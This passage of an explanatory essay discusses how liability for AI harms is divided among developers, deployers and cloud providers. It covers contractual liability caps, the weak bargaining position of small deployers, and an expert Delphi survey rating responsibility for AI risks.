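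Caps also have legitimate uses. A developer that earns $120,000 from a customer could not sensibly accept unlimited liability for everything the customer builds. If it had to, it might raise its prices or ban medical uses. For a related reason, US law caps liability for nuclear accidents at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Kierans and colleagues point out that this cap limits compensation but not the damage an accident could do. A contract for AI could set a higher cap for injuries than for ordinary business losses, and require insurance up to that amount.

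Small deployers have little chance of getting such a clause. Roche negotiated its recall clause as part of a deal worth more than $1 billion at the outset, and large banks helped Anthropic design its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A company that spends $120,000 a year will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms or look for another model, whose developer may offer much the same terms.

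The EU directive helps small companies that supply software components by letting them ask the manufacturer to give up its right to recover money from them. This does not help the notes company, which buys its main component from a much larger supplier.

In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies fail to cooperate because they can agree only on how to split the revenue. This suggests that an enforceable contract that also set a minimum for each company's safety work could give both the same gains as regulation. Drug companies already put specific safety tasks and deadlines in their contracts, but regulators require many of those terms, so the weaker partner doesn't have to bargain for them.

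### Whom experts hold responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can change their answers. For risks within their expertise, the experts rated how responsible each of seven groups was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily).

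Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received similar ratings for most. People affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One participant argued that model developers decide the design and default settings that shape a system's outputs. Saeri and colleagues compare this pattern with medicines, where patients suffer the side effects but manufacturers and regulators have the main duty to prevent them.

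Companies that provide computing, cloud services or data received comparatively low ratings for responsibility. A low rating may be reasonable for a company that only rents out machines, but AWS does much more than that on Bedrock, so a rating for cloud companies in general is a poor guide to what AWS should do.

The survey is good evidence of what these experts believed in late 2025. They agreed most closely on the highest and lowest ratings, so the support for giving developers a large role was not just an average of opposing views. But they could read one another's arguments between rounds, so their 272 final answers were not independent. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis.

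The ratings don't show how to divide a particular duty. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, ability and causal influence, so a developer could get a 5 because it caused a risk, could reduce the risk, or, in the expert's view, ought to reduce it. Several groups can also get a 5 for the same risk, because the ratings are not shares of a total. To decide whether Anthropic or the notes company should do more about wrong doses, a regulator would need to know how many errors each could prevent and at what cost.
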